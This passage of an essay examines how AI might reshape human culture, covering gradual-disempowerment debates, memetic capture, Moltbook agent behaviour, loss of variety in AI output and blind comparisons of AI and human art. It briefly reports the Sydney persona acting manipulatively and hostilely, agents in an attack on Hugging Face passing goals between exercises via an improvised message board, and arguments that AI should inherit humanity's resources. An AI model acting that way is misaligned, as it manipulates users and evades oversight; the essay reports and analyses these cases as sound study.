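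The size of the danger is also open to dispute. One reader asked why the argument wouldn't apply to social media, where a platform can spread an idea whether or not its believers are sane or powerful. If the parallel holds, the reader thought, the likely harm is milder than human extinction. The reader put the chance of an existentially bad outcome at perhaps one in ten, assuming people have capable AI advisers that do what their users intend. Without such advisers, the reader expected things to go wrong anyway. These are one person's guesses, but the parallel is useful because social media has already weakened the link between an idea's spread and its believers' welfare.

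Kulveit expects variants that persuade people to spend their resources on spreading the variant through AI systems. He thinks this is more likely than mass self-destruction like the cattle-killing. In the comments he gives examples such as the belief that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and should receive its wealth. But such a variant depends on human donors, and people who have lost everything cannot give, so some host dependence would remain until AI systems could obtain the resources themselves.

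### Whether human customers would keep control

In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and that the end of this constraint is a reason for concern. But he thinks people could still constrain culture by choosing what to consume. Even if AI systems did all the work and produced most songs, films and arguments, people would still own land, shares and other capital, and would pay for culture with the income. An ideology in favour of human extinction would sell badly because people have a strong instinct to stay alive.

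Davidson also describes how bad culture might correct itself. People exploited by AI content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would instead copy those who chose more wisely and prospered. This pressure would apply even to AI-to-AI culture, because people would prefer to deal with AI systems that were good for them. He says the argument is not conclusive, and that he would worry much more if people lost their wealth and legal protection.

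Kulveit replied that Davidson takes consumers' preferences as given, as economists usually do, but that culture largely creates those preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture can change what customers want to buy. He pointed to anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that he says influence American political debate and even Elon Musk's thinking. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems producing the culture and so would still control the source of their preferences. He added that the accounts' ideas had not stopped Musk from being exceptionally productive. Another participant, writing on Kulveit's behalf, asked why people already produce clickbait. Companies that own AI systems might compete to make the most clickable material, whatever their shareholders would want to watch.

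Kulveit is right that wealth does not protect people from changes in what they want. But human culture has always shaped preferences too, through schools, churches and advertising. His reply shows that consumer choice is a weak safeguard, but not that AI systems would push preferences in a harmful direction. The self-correction Davidson describes works best when the harm is quick and visible. Copying high-status people can also spread harmful practices, as it did when foot-binding spread downwards from the rich.

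A commenter on Davidson's essay compares the dispute with the decline of European kings. Royal courts read Voltaire because he was wittier than the few writers who defended them, and some rulers came to believe arguments for giving up power. AI writers might similarly persuade people to hand power to machines. In the commenter's view, the important difference is that witty writers were scarce in the eighteenth century, whereas people who wanted a culture friendly to humans could fund only one per cent of AI writers and still get material about as engaging as everyone else's. This argument assumes that there is a limit to how engaging anything can be, and that the limit is cheap to reach.

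David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered Davidson differently in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a careers service and a podcast. He agreed that as long as people have money, somebody will find it worthwhile to make culture for them. But he expects this to become a small niche beside a much larger and faster exchange among machines. The niche may last if property rights do, but he fears the larger system could easily overrun it.

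Human-oriented culture can be a small share of all culture and still give people more good music, teaching and conversation than they have now. They might be worse off, though, if that niche were insecure. Duvenaud says the pressure to change people's minds would be greatest while they still had votes or vetoes, and might ease once they no longer mattered. On his account, the survival of human-oriented culture depends on whether courts and governments keep protecting people who no longer contribute much to the economy.

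### Memetic capture

If culture shapes what people want, they may fail to notice when it changes them for the worse. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, defines memetic capture as a process in which AI systems gradually displace the ways human communities produce, select, pass on and contest cultural variants. Culture then no longer mainly serves human flourishing or responds to human preferences, and people can no longer recognise the displacement.

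Sahoo describes three ways this could happen. AI systems may outcompete human makers on cost and personalisation, take over choosing what people see, or replace people as partners in conversation. He considers the third the most profound change. Someone who works out their values by arguing with friends gets answers from people with lives and interests of their own. If a chatbot replaces those friends, Sahoo thinks the link between culture and human experience breaks.

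The idea is hard to test because it requires that people can't recognise what is happening. Contentment could mean that a culture serves people well, or that it has captured them completely. Sahoo proposes a partial remedy, an index that takes a weighted average of four scores: the human share of widely consumed works, the human share of decisions about distribution, the amount and depth of contact between people, and diversity. A country with scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 would get 0.45 if all four had equal weight.

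Such an index could reveal a change that nobody felt. But it measures how much people control a culture, not how well the culture serves them. A society would score very high on human production if people wrote all of its sermons, even if every sermon recommended foot-binding.

### Hanson's hopes for digital minds

Robin Hanson applies the same evolutionary theory but takes a much more favourable view of AI culture. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he considers human-level AI and emulations (computer copies of human brains). Owners could make such minds faster than the economy grew, so unless regulation prevented it, competition would push the minds' wages down to the cost of running them. Groups with bad norms would then fail, as peasant communities with bad norms once did, and selection between cultures would return.

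If the minds can suffer, this benefit would come partly from their suffering. Hanson acknowledges that they could succumb to poverty, disease and war as easily as people did several centuries ago. A reader asked whether a virtual world couldn't easily prevent these, especially disease. Perhaps it could, but protecting the minds from failure would also remove some of the selection that Hanson wants.

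Stronger selection would not guarantee better-adapted norms, even on Hanson's account. He expects easy communication to push digital minds towards a single culture, although the move from human to digital life might create new differences. He also sees no reason for their norms to drift less than ours. He concludes that we would have a reason to prefer digital minds if they might solve cultural drift.

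Hanson's main condition is that people must not tie AI systems to human culture. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that people who resist more capitalism in their own lives will still let it shape the world of AI. People might instead love AI systems so much that they shield them from market competition, or fear them so much that they pass laws forcing AI to keep human values. Hanson describes such control as a kind of slavery and, in his post on digital minds, counts continued drift among the neglected downsides of AI safety work.

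In the first reply under *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, a reader asks why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut people out. Another reader says that Hanson uses "adaptive" to mean several different things. A culture may spread well, or help its members have children. An AI system may be copied onto more computers because it earns profits for its owner. Success in one of these respects can mean failure in another, and the second reader notes that modern capitalist societies have very low birth rates, which is the problem that worries Hanson.

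These objections are persuasive if the question is whether AI culture would be good for humans. Hanson's proposal would make the covariance in Price's equation large again, but growth would now mean the growth of AI populations. Stronger selection for that growth would make a norm of looking after people disappear faster whenever the norm slowed it. Hanson can accept this more easily than most people because he cares about civilisation continuing to innovate, and he is willing to let digital minds change their values about as far as people would have changed theirs without them. Anyone who wants a culture that serves people has reason to be alarmed by the same lack of ties to human culture.

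### Sydney, glue on pizza and GPT-4o

Researchers can test parts of this theory by observing existing AI systems. To show that an idea had escaped human selection, they would have to find AI systems passing it on and keeping it going without help from people. To show that the escape was dangerous, they would also need evidence that the idea harmed people and that the harm didn't slow its spread.

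The best-known early case is Sydney, a persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. It was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and according to Kulveit and colleagues this material entered the training data of later models. They report that Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, fell into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. They suggest that Sydney could be a cultural strain that spreads because machines represent and reproduce it easily.

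A simpler explanation also fits the observed facts. People found Sydney entertaining and did most of the spreading, and someone still had to write the prompt. A model that has read about Sydney may imitate it for the same reason that it can imitate Hamlet. Kulveit and colleagues say that the actual harm was small and that companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour, so people selected against the persona. People recognised what was happening almost immediately, so Sydney doesn't fit Sahoo's definition of memetic capture, though he calls it a very small-scale case.

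A sillier example in Kulveit's essay began in May 2024, when Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, an idea from an 11-year-old Reddit joke. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article when they recommended an eighth of a cup of glue. The mistake passed from machine to human and back to machine, but people kept it going because it was funny, and there is no sign that glue became a normal ingredient.

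People may come to defend an AI system, as some users did with GPT-4o. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it tried to retire GPT-4o, and users who had formed intense relationships with the older model protested until the company reversed the decision. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud called this an emergent culture that nobody in particular had wanted, and an early sign that people will campaign to give AI systems resources. He said it was not in itself an example of disempowerment, because people wanted more GPT-4o and got it.

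The episode therefore supports Davidson at least as well as Duvenaud, because paying customers overruled a large company. It would support Kulveit if the attachment was harmful and came from conversations with the model, but we can't tell from a protest whether either was true. Many people also campaign to save television series, and those campaigns aren't taken as evidence that a series controls its viewers.

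### Conventions and Moltbook

Laboratory experiments give clearer evidence that AI systems can develop shared conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired agents based on language models and rewarded them when both chose the same name. Populations settled on a common name without central direction. Groups could develop strong preferences even when individual agents had none, and a committed minority could replace one convention with another.

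The result means that testing each model alone may not reveal how a group of them will behave. However, the researchers set the reward, and nothing of value depended on which name won. The experiment shows that AI systems can form a convention together, but not that they would form harmful ones or keep any convention going after the game ended.

Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, is closer to ordinary social life but much harder to interpret. Its owners claimed it had 1.5 million agents, but Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* cites the security firm Wiz's finding that about 17,000 people were behind them, or roughly 88 agents per person. Li traced three of the six themes that went viral to accounts whose irregular timing suggested human intervention. A fourth showed a mixed pattern, and the other two came from accounts with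 too few posts to classify.

Some of the most alarming posts may have been marketing. According to ETV Bharat's *The Curious Case Of 'AI-Only' Social Platform Moltbook* (2026), Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute checked the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He linked two to people promoting AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that didn't exist.

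Even apparent copying between agents often involved their owners. Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* describes an agent that advised others to build useful things while their owners slept. Another agent replied that it was stealing the idea and that its owner had just approved a nightly routine. If the exchange was genuine, a practice passed from one AI system to another, but only after a person agreed to it.

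Studies of the whole site disagree about how much the agents affected one another. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and drifted from the personalities in their descriptions. They also adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that votes carried little information, that agents rarely argued or returned one another's attention, and that changes to their instructions could alter behaviour overnight. The paper attributes the agents' uniform vocabulary and flattering tone to the underlying models.

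These findings may be partly compatible. An agent can pick up the form of a community's posts without taking in any of their ideas. The response to upvotes is also ambiguous, since an owner who sees a post succeed may tell the agent to write more. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents' behaviour as depending mainly on a configuration file, usually written by a person, and much less on social feedback. But some agents are allowed to edit this file. Such an edit could last and affect everything the agent later wrote, so cultural change without human help is more plausible among these agents.

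Moltbook posts can also reach future systems through training. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models on the posts and compared them with models trained on the same amount of human writing. The researchers used the posts deliberately, but a company that collected text from the web without filtering it could train on them by accident.

The clearest sign of transmission comes from outside Moltbook. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) reports that AI agents involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used an improvised message board to pass information and goals from one test exercise to another. This was a single incident, and it provides little evidence about whether such goals would last.

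## Whether AI-made culture loses variety

If most AI systems tend to copy the same things, AI-generated culture could become uniform without containing anything harmful. Variety is therefore a sensible first criterion for comparing it with human culture.

Variety is different from originality, though critics often mention them together. A collection of works has variety if the works differ from one another, while a work is original if it departs from what came before. If ten composers who used to write in five familiar styles all switched to a single style that nobody had heard before, their music would become more original but less varied.

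### Why variety might matter

Some people value variety for its own sake, and regret the death of a language even if its last speakers were happy to switch. This is reasonable, but variety can't be the only consideration, since the end of foot-binding also removed a custom and hardly anyone counts that as a loss.

Variety also helps later invention, because people make many new things by combining old ones. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs and fifty only 1,225, so losing half the ideas removes about three-quarters of the possible pairs. Most of those pairs would be useless, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones. John Stuart Mill similarly argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should try different ways of living to find out which are worth adopting.

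Variety can also protect against error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) describes how mistakes become correlated when many employers or lenders rely on one algorithm. Suppose each of ten employers has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they all use the same model, the chance rises to one in five, even though no employer has become less accurate. Group selection also needs variety between groups, which is why it did little against foot-binding.

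If ten employers use the same model to judge applicants, they can all make the same mistakes, and wording their rejection letters differently doesn't prevent this. So it matters a great deal whether AI makes people's ideas more alike or only their phrasing.

### The image-caption loop

The most vivid evidence of lost variety comes from an experiment by Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, published in *Patterns* in January 2026. As Milton reports in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, the researchers started with 100 varied prompts of up to 30 words each. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, made a picture from a prompt. Another AI system, LLaVA, described the picture, and the generator made a new picture from that description.

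After 100 rounds, the pictures had settled into just 12 themes, including gothic cathedrals, stormy lighthouses and sports. One prompt described a prime minister trying to win support for a fragile peace deal. The first image showed a man in a suit, the 34th showed a classical library, and the last showed a luxurious sitting room with red sofas.

The researchers saw the same pattern across four image generators and four captioning systems, and when they used longer prompts or more randomness. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures became stable after about 100 but sometimes switched to another generic theme several hundred rounds later. Hintze thinks the themes come largely from the training data, which reflect what people choose to photograph.

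Elgammal (2026), in *Visual elevator music*, points out that nobody retrained the systems during the experiment, so repeated use was enough to make the images generic. His conclusion that cultural stagnation is already happening goes too far, because the experiment's loop leaves out most of what people do with AI images, such as throwing away a dull picture or asking for something else. The loop is a fair model of AI-to-AI culture with almost no selection, but it poorly represents the work of an illustrator who rejects most of the images a machine produces.

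The loss also depends on the subject. An earlier loop study, *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found that in chains that began with toilets, toilets were present less than 40 per cent of the time from the tenth round onwards. Fire hydrants showed a similar decline, but people, elephants, trains and apples did not.

### Why copying drifts towards what learners expect

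In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish offered a general explanation by mathematically analysing iterated learning, in which each learner learns from what an earlier learner produced. Each learner starts with a prior, which is how probable they consider each belief before seeing any evidence, and updates it to a posterior after seeing the evidence. If all learners share the same prior and each picks a belief at random in proportion to its posterior probability, the chance that a learner far along the chain holds a given belief approaches that belief's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

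Suppose that people take turns copying a rough drawing of an animal. Each expects a cat with probability 0.7 and an owl with probability 0.3. They draw the animal they believe they saw, and 80 per cent of the time the drawing looks like that animal to the next person. The posterior probability of a cat is then:

- if the drawing looks like a cat: (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.903
- if the drawing looks like an owl: (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.368

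When one person draws a cat, the next sees a cat 80 per cent of the time and an owl 20 per cent of the time. The chance that the next person also settles on a cat is 0.8 × 0.903 + 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.796. When someone draws an owl, the chance that the next person settles on a cat is 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.475. The long-run share of cats, s, must stay the same from one step to the next, so s = 0.796s + 0.475(1 − s). This gives s = 0.70, the same as the prior.

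| Copies made | Share of cats if every chain starts with an owl | Share of cats if every chain starts with a cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

After five copies, the original animal makes almost no difference. More accurate drawings would only delay this. If drawings looked right 95 per cent of the time, about half the chains that began with an owl would show a cat after five copies, and the share would still eventually reach 70 per cent.

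Owls never disappear in this example. Across many chains, 30 per cent of the drawings are still owls, so the drawings stay varied even though they no longer depend on how each chain began. They become uniform only if something else is added, such as learners who always choose the most likely answer. Suppose drawings look right only 65 per cent of the time. Even when a drawing looks like an owl, a cat is still more likely, with a probability of 0.56, so these learners always draw a cat and owls disappear after one copy.

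The image-caption loop fits part of this theory, because the starting prompts stopped mattering and the final themes apparently reflected patterns the systems had learned from their training data. But people photograph far more than 12 kinds of thing, so common subjects probably made up a larger share of the systems' output than of that data.

### What happens when people do the copying

In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments that ran the loop with people. One person reproduced an unfamiliar story or drawing from memory, the next person reproduced that version, and so on. Stories became shorter and more conventional as they lost details that English readers found strange. A drawing of a stylised Egyptian owl gradually turned into a cat.

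In a later experiment, Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky (2007) had people learn a relation between two quantities and used each person's answers to teach the next. Some chains began with a U-shaped relation or random points, but most ended with a straight rising line. Large groups can also converge without forming a chain. Guilbeault and colleagues describe experiments in which separate groups invented similar systems of categories for unfamiliar things, although their members began with quite different preferences.

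So a loop that drifts towards the familiar isn't enough to show that machines are worse than people. Elgammal says that captions lose detail whether a human or a machine writes them. A fair test would run human and machine chains from the same prompts and compare their final outputs.

People may still have an advantage, because communities expect different things. If one community settles on cats 70 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, and both otherwise settle on the same other animal, their drawings would match with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. If both communities instead used one AI system that settled on cats 70 per cent of the time, the probability would rise to 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Each chain converges in both cases, but the shared system also makes the communities more alike.

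Comparisons of finished work suggest that this advantage is real. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites research that found collections of human work to be substantially more diverse than collections written by language models.

### Similar answers from different models

The advantage would shrink if AI systems also differed from one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this on more than 70 language models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. They compared the answers using embeddings, which represent a text as a direction in a space with many dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if the directions are identical and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

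In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Models from different companies sometimes used the same whole phrases when asked for an advertisement for iPhone cases. When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, the plotted answers formed two clusters, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

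For comparison, Jiang and colleagues note that randomly paired answers had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that most of these pairs answer different requests, so little similarity is expected. They instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8.

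This makes the effect look smaller, but some of it remains. Even with a setting meant to increase variety, 61.2 per cent of pairs in the original study scored above 0.8, about two to three times as many. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled 2,150 of the original answers about time and found a river in 90.2 per cent of them and weaving, supposedly the second cluster, in only 3.3 per cent. They also tested newer models on twelve topics, and time was among the least varied.

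Neither team established how often people would choose a river, a comparison at least as old as Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few responses from paid online participants but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected that AI had written most of them. The models' answers are clearly repetitive, but it is still unknown how much more repetitive they are than people's answers to the same requests, and this is becoming harder to find out.

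### When people write and draw with AI

Most AI work today reaches the public through a person who can change it. In the best-known experiment on this, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked people to write short stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) summarises the results: the ideas made individual stories more novel and useful, especially for the least creative writers, but also made the stories more alike.

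To check this result, Liu and Shu measured the 293 stories again with three different embedding models in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026). The original loss of variety was 0.56 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is how much the stories written without AI vary. Using the same kind of measure, Liu and Shu found a somewhat smaller loss with all three models, from 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations.

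Liu and Shu are much more critical of studies that compare websites before and after ChatGPT. Some embedding models give longer texts higher similarity scores, whatever their topic. Average similarity among the same 20,000 Reddit comments was 0.904 when Liu and Shu cut them to 10 words and 0.968 when they cut them to 150. That difference is eight times the change that Liu had earlier interpreted as conservative comments growing more alike after late 2022. Two technical Stack Exchange sites also appeared to become more uniform after ChatGPT, but this effect disappeared once Liu and Shu accounted for longer answers.

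Burtch measured wording and ideas separately in 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. Programmers often set a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random results repeatable. Even before ChatGPT, many chose 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 at least once rose from about 42 per cent at ChatGPT's release to 91.9 per cent in May 2026. The wording of the code as a whole also became more alike, but Burtch found no significant convergence in how contestants approached the problems.

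His explanation is that variety is lost only in the choices people leave to AI. A contestant may specify an algorithm, for example, but not care how the program loads its data. If this is right, ideas will converge too once people let AI choose them. There was already slight evidence of this, since approaches were somewhat more similar in contests with more AI-written code, on one of two measures. Kaggle also rewards contestants for doing better than their rivals, which gives them a reason to try something different.

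Results in other studies vary with the task. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports no homogenising effect on student essays. But in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), teams of humans and AI produced less varied advertisements than human-only teams. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that as more people used AI, individual works improved but the works as a group became less varied.

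In visual art, variety can grow and become harder to find at the same time. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, followed 31,076 digital artists from August 2021 to December 2023 and looked for works whose subjects extended the range already on the platform. AI users came to produce more of these works than similar artists without AI, mainly because they produced more of everything, but the share of their works that extended the range fell. For example, an artist might go from ten pictures a month, one of them new, to forty pictures with two new ones. The platform then gets twice as many new pictures from that artist, but someone who picks one of the artist's pictures at random is half as likely to see a new one.

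### Models trained on the output of other models

AI-generated work can also reduce variety by becoming training data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, had it write text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive nonsense. The researchers called this model collapse.

AI-made culture can lose variety by chance alone. Suppose one story in a hundred is about beekeeping, and a model writes a hundred new stories with the same probabilities. There is a 37 per cent chance that none will be about beekeeping. If none is, a successor trained only on those hundred stories cannot learn the subject, so the loss is permanent. Each later generation may lose other subjects in the same way.

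However, developers can keep the old stories when they add new ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compares replacing the data in each round with adding new data to the old. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow steadily, so after ten rounds it is ten times the error after one. If the data accumulate, each round adds less error than the one before (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on), so the total is about 1.55 times the first round's error after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65 times. Experiments with models that generate text and images showed a similar contrast.

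Keeping the human originals therefore limits collapse, even when machine-made material greatly outnumbers them. It doesn't make new work more varied than the old, and it works only if somebody keeps storing and using the originals.

### New moves in Go and chess

AI can also introduce ideas that people had missed. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After programs surpassed the best humans, players made previously unrecorded moves more often, and such moves became more closely linked to good play.

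Other changes in the game might explain this, but *Computers and chess masters* describes another study by Shin's team in which Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while players in the Korean Army, who had no access, did not.

More originality need not mean more variety, though. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, human moves have increasingly matched those that a program similar to AlphaGo Zero would choose, with a steep rise since such a program became public in 2017. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that these programs are now ubiquitous in serious study. Players may therefore have become less like past players and more like one another. In Go that can be an improvement, because some moves are better than others. The same reasoning would not apply to a novelist who gave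 up an unusual style to match everyone else.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a deliberate search for chess ideas that human players lacked in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing itself. Grandmasters could use some of these ideas after seeing only a few examples. But *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that games remain a rare case of machine discoveries changing how people solve problems.

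There is some evidence of novelty outside games. In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026), pairs of AI systems produced more novel ideas than pairs of people in all three tasks. But the ideas could still lack variety if many AI pairs came up with the same few unusual ones.

### Which losses are avoidable

Relying on a few models makes otherwise separate people and communities more alike. Competition between developers would help only if their systems differed, and Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies gave similar answers, which suggests that many don't. Letting people alter the models may work better. In the art study by Zhou and colleagues, early gains went mostly to a few prolific AI users, but more people contributed after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which artists could adapt for unusual subjects. Among artists who adopted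 AI, the top tenth's share of the works that broke new ground fell from nearly 35 per cent before the tools arrived to about 23 per cent by the end of 2023. Among artists without AI, it stayed above 30 per cent.

Training choices also cause some of the loss. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He compared essays that people wrote alone, with a basic language model, and with a version further trained on human feedback. Only the version trained on feedback made the essays significantly more alike. Developers have a reason to keep that training, because it makes models more helpful, but they can also reward unusual answers. Instructions in the prompt have some effect too. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the obvious metaphor, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. However,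 the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase, and more answers couldn't be classified.

The image-caption loop drifted because no people were involved to reject dull results or introduce new subjects. Involving people is one remedy, though a program that rewarded unfamiliar results might partly replace them.

AI-generated culture is therefore likely to be less varied by default, at least where people leave the important choices to similar models. The evidence is stronger for style than for ideas, and it doesn't show that the loss is inevitable. Loss seems unavoidable only when learners receive incomplete information and fill the gaps with what they expect. People do this too, as Bartlett's retellers did. In both cases, a record of the original limits the damage, because anyone who doubts the latest copy can go back to it.

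## Whether it matters who made a work

Variety is a feature of whole collections, but many people object to individual works of AI art. They would reject even a good poem by a machine because no person wrote it. They object to its provenance, meaning who or what made it and how. If readers could always tell a machine's poem from a person's, they could simply say that the machine's was worse. Several experiments suggest that they often can't, so anyone who cares about provenance has to explain why it should matter when readers can't detect it in the text.

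### Blind comparisons

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared language models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Each writer and model wrote up to 450 words in the style of a prize-winning author such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, using 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the scene. Readers then saw one human and one machine passage side by side, unlabelled, and chose the better written. In a separate task they also saw the real author's passage and chose the closer imitation. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college graduates recruited online.

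The experts mostly rejected the machine passages. The researchers then fine-tuned one model, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. After this, the experts preferred the machine passages.

| Share choosing the AI passage | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% |
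| Closer to the author, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author, fine-tuned models | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report most of these results as odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than percentages. They divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so a 70–30 split becomes (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing clichés. A detection program flagged 97 per cent of the passages from prompted models as AI writing, but only 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned models. The experts had apparently disliked a recognisable machine style. Training and running a model that mostly lacked this style cost a median of $81 per author.

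The contest was narrow. It compared the models only with younger writers imitating Han Kang, not with Han Kang herself, and those writers had 20 samples while the fine-tuned models had whole books. The researchers also took the content of each scene from a real passage, so neither side had to decide what was worth writing about. Keeping a whole novel coherent is a different skill, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say that models could not yet do it without help.

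Less controlled tests have produced similar results. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54 per cent preferred the AI ones. For pictures, much of the evidence comes from the AI Art Turing Test, which the blogger Scott Alexander ran in 2024. More than 11,000 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and the median person classified 60 per cent correctly. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that the two pictures people most often named as their favourite were both AI-made. But the AI pictures were submitted by people who make AI art, so they were hardly typical of AI output.

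The best-known result of this kind is from 2024, when Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked people to tell AI-generated poems from poems by famous poets. Participants were right only 46.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, as the journalist Max Read recounts in Read Max's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*. People who score below chance can partly tell the two styles apart, but they attribute each to the wrong maker. Porter and Machery thought that non-experts found the AI poems easier to follow, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI.

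### What a preference can show

These results show what people like at first sight when they don't know the source. That would be very useful to a publisher, but it is weaker evidence of quality, especially where readers disagree. In the first round of Chakrabarty's experiment, general readers' agreement about which passage was better written was 0.08, where 0 is no more than chance and 1 is complete agreement. The experts' agreement was 0.41, and 0.67 when they judged the fine-tuned models. The general readers' 57 per cent is therefore a slight preference among people with very different tastes.

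Quick judgements may also miss what takes time to appreciate. A commenter on Read's essay recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge undergraduates poems without the poets' names, and that the students tended to prefer mediocre poems and dismiss difficult ones. The *New York Times* quiz called a line from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, "As well ask men what they think of stone", clunky. *hot take problems with ai prose*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it perhaps the strongest sentence in the quiz. But defenders of human writing can't simply appeal to trained taste, because Chakrabarty's experts had it and chose the passages from fine-tuned models 58 per cent of the time.

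AI models also have an advantage in side-by-side tests, because these tests resemble the human ratings used to train them. People can prefer a work in a brief comparison and still tire of it when they spend longer with it.

Read suspects that many participants want to prefer human writing, so they guess which passage a person wrote, often wrongly, and call it better. Chen and colleagues found the association Read would expect in the picture test. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made when it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between people and between pictures. The link appeared for all 50 pictures. Among the people most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-made favourite, compared with 60 per cent of those who liked AI art most. In every group, at least a third of people chose an AI-made favourite that they believed a person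 had made.

This association could run either way. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may assume that a person made it because they find it moving. Chen and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 people rated each poem before judging its source. Each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point increase in the chance that a reader would call the poem human. Readers' guesses about the source may still have affected their ratings, since a reader may suspect a machine from the first line.

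A test that never mentions AI is more informative. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. They had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in 30 of Queneau's styles, paired each passage with Queneau's own, and asked people which better fitted the named style. One group saw no labels and no reference to AI, and chose GPT-4's version 55.3 per cent of the time. These readers had little reason to look for AI writing, so Read's explanation can't account for everything. Queneau was at a disadvantage, though, because the readers saw his French in English translation.

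### The same work under a different label

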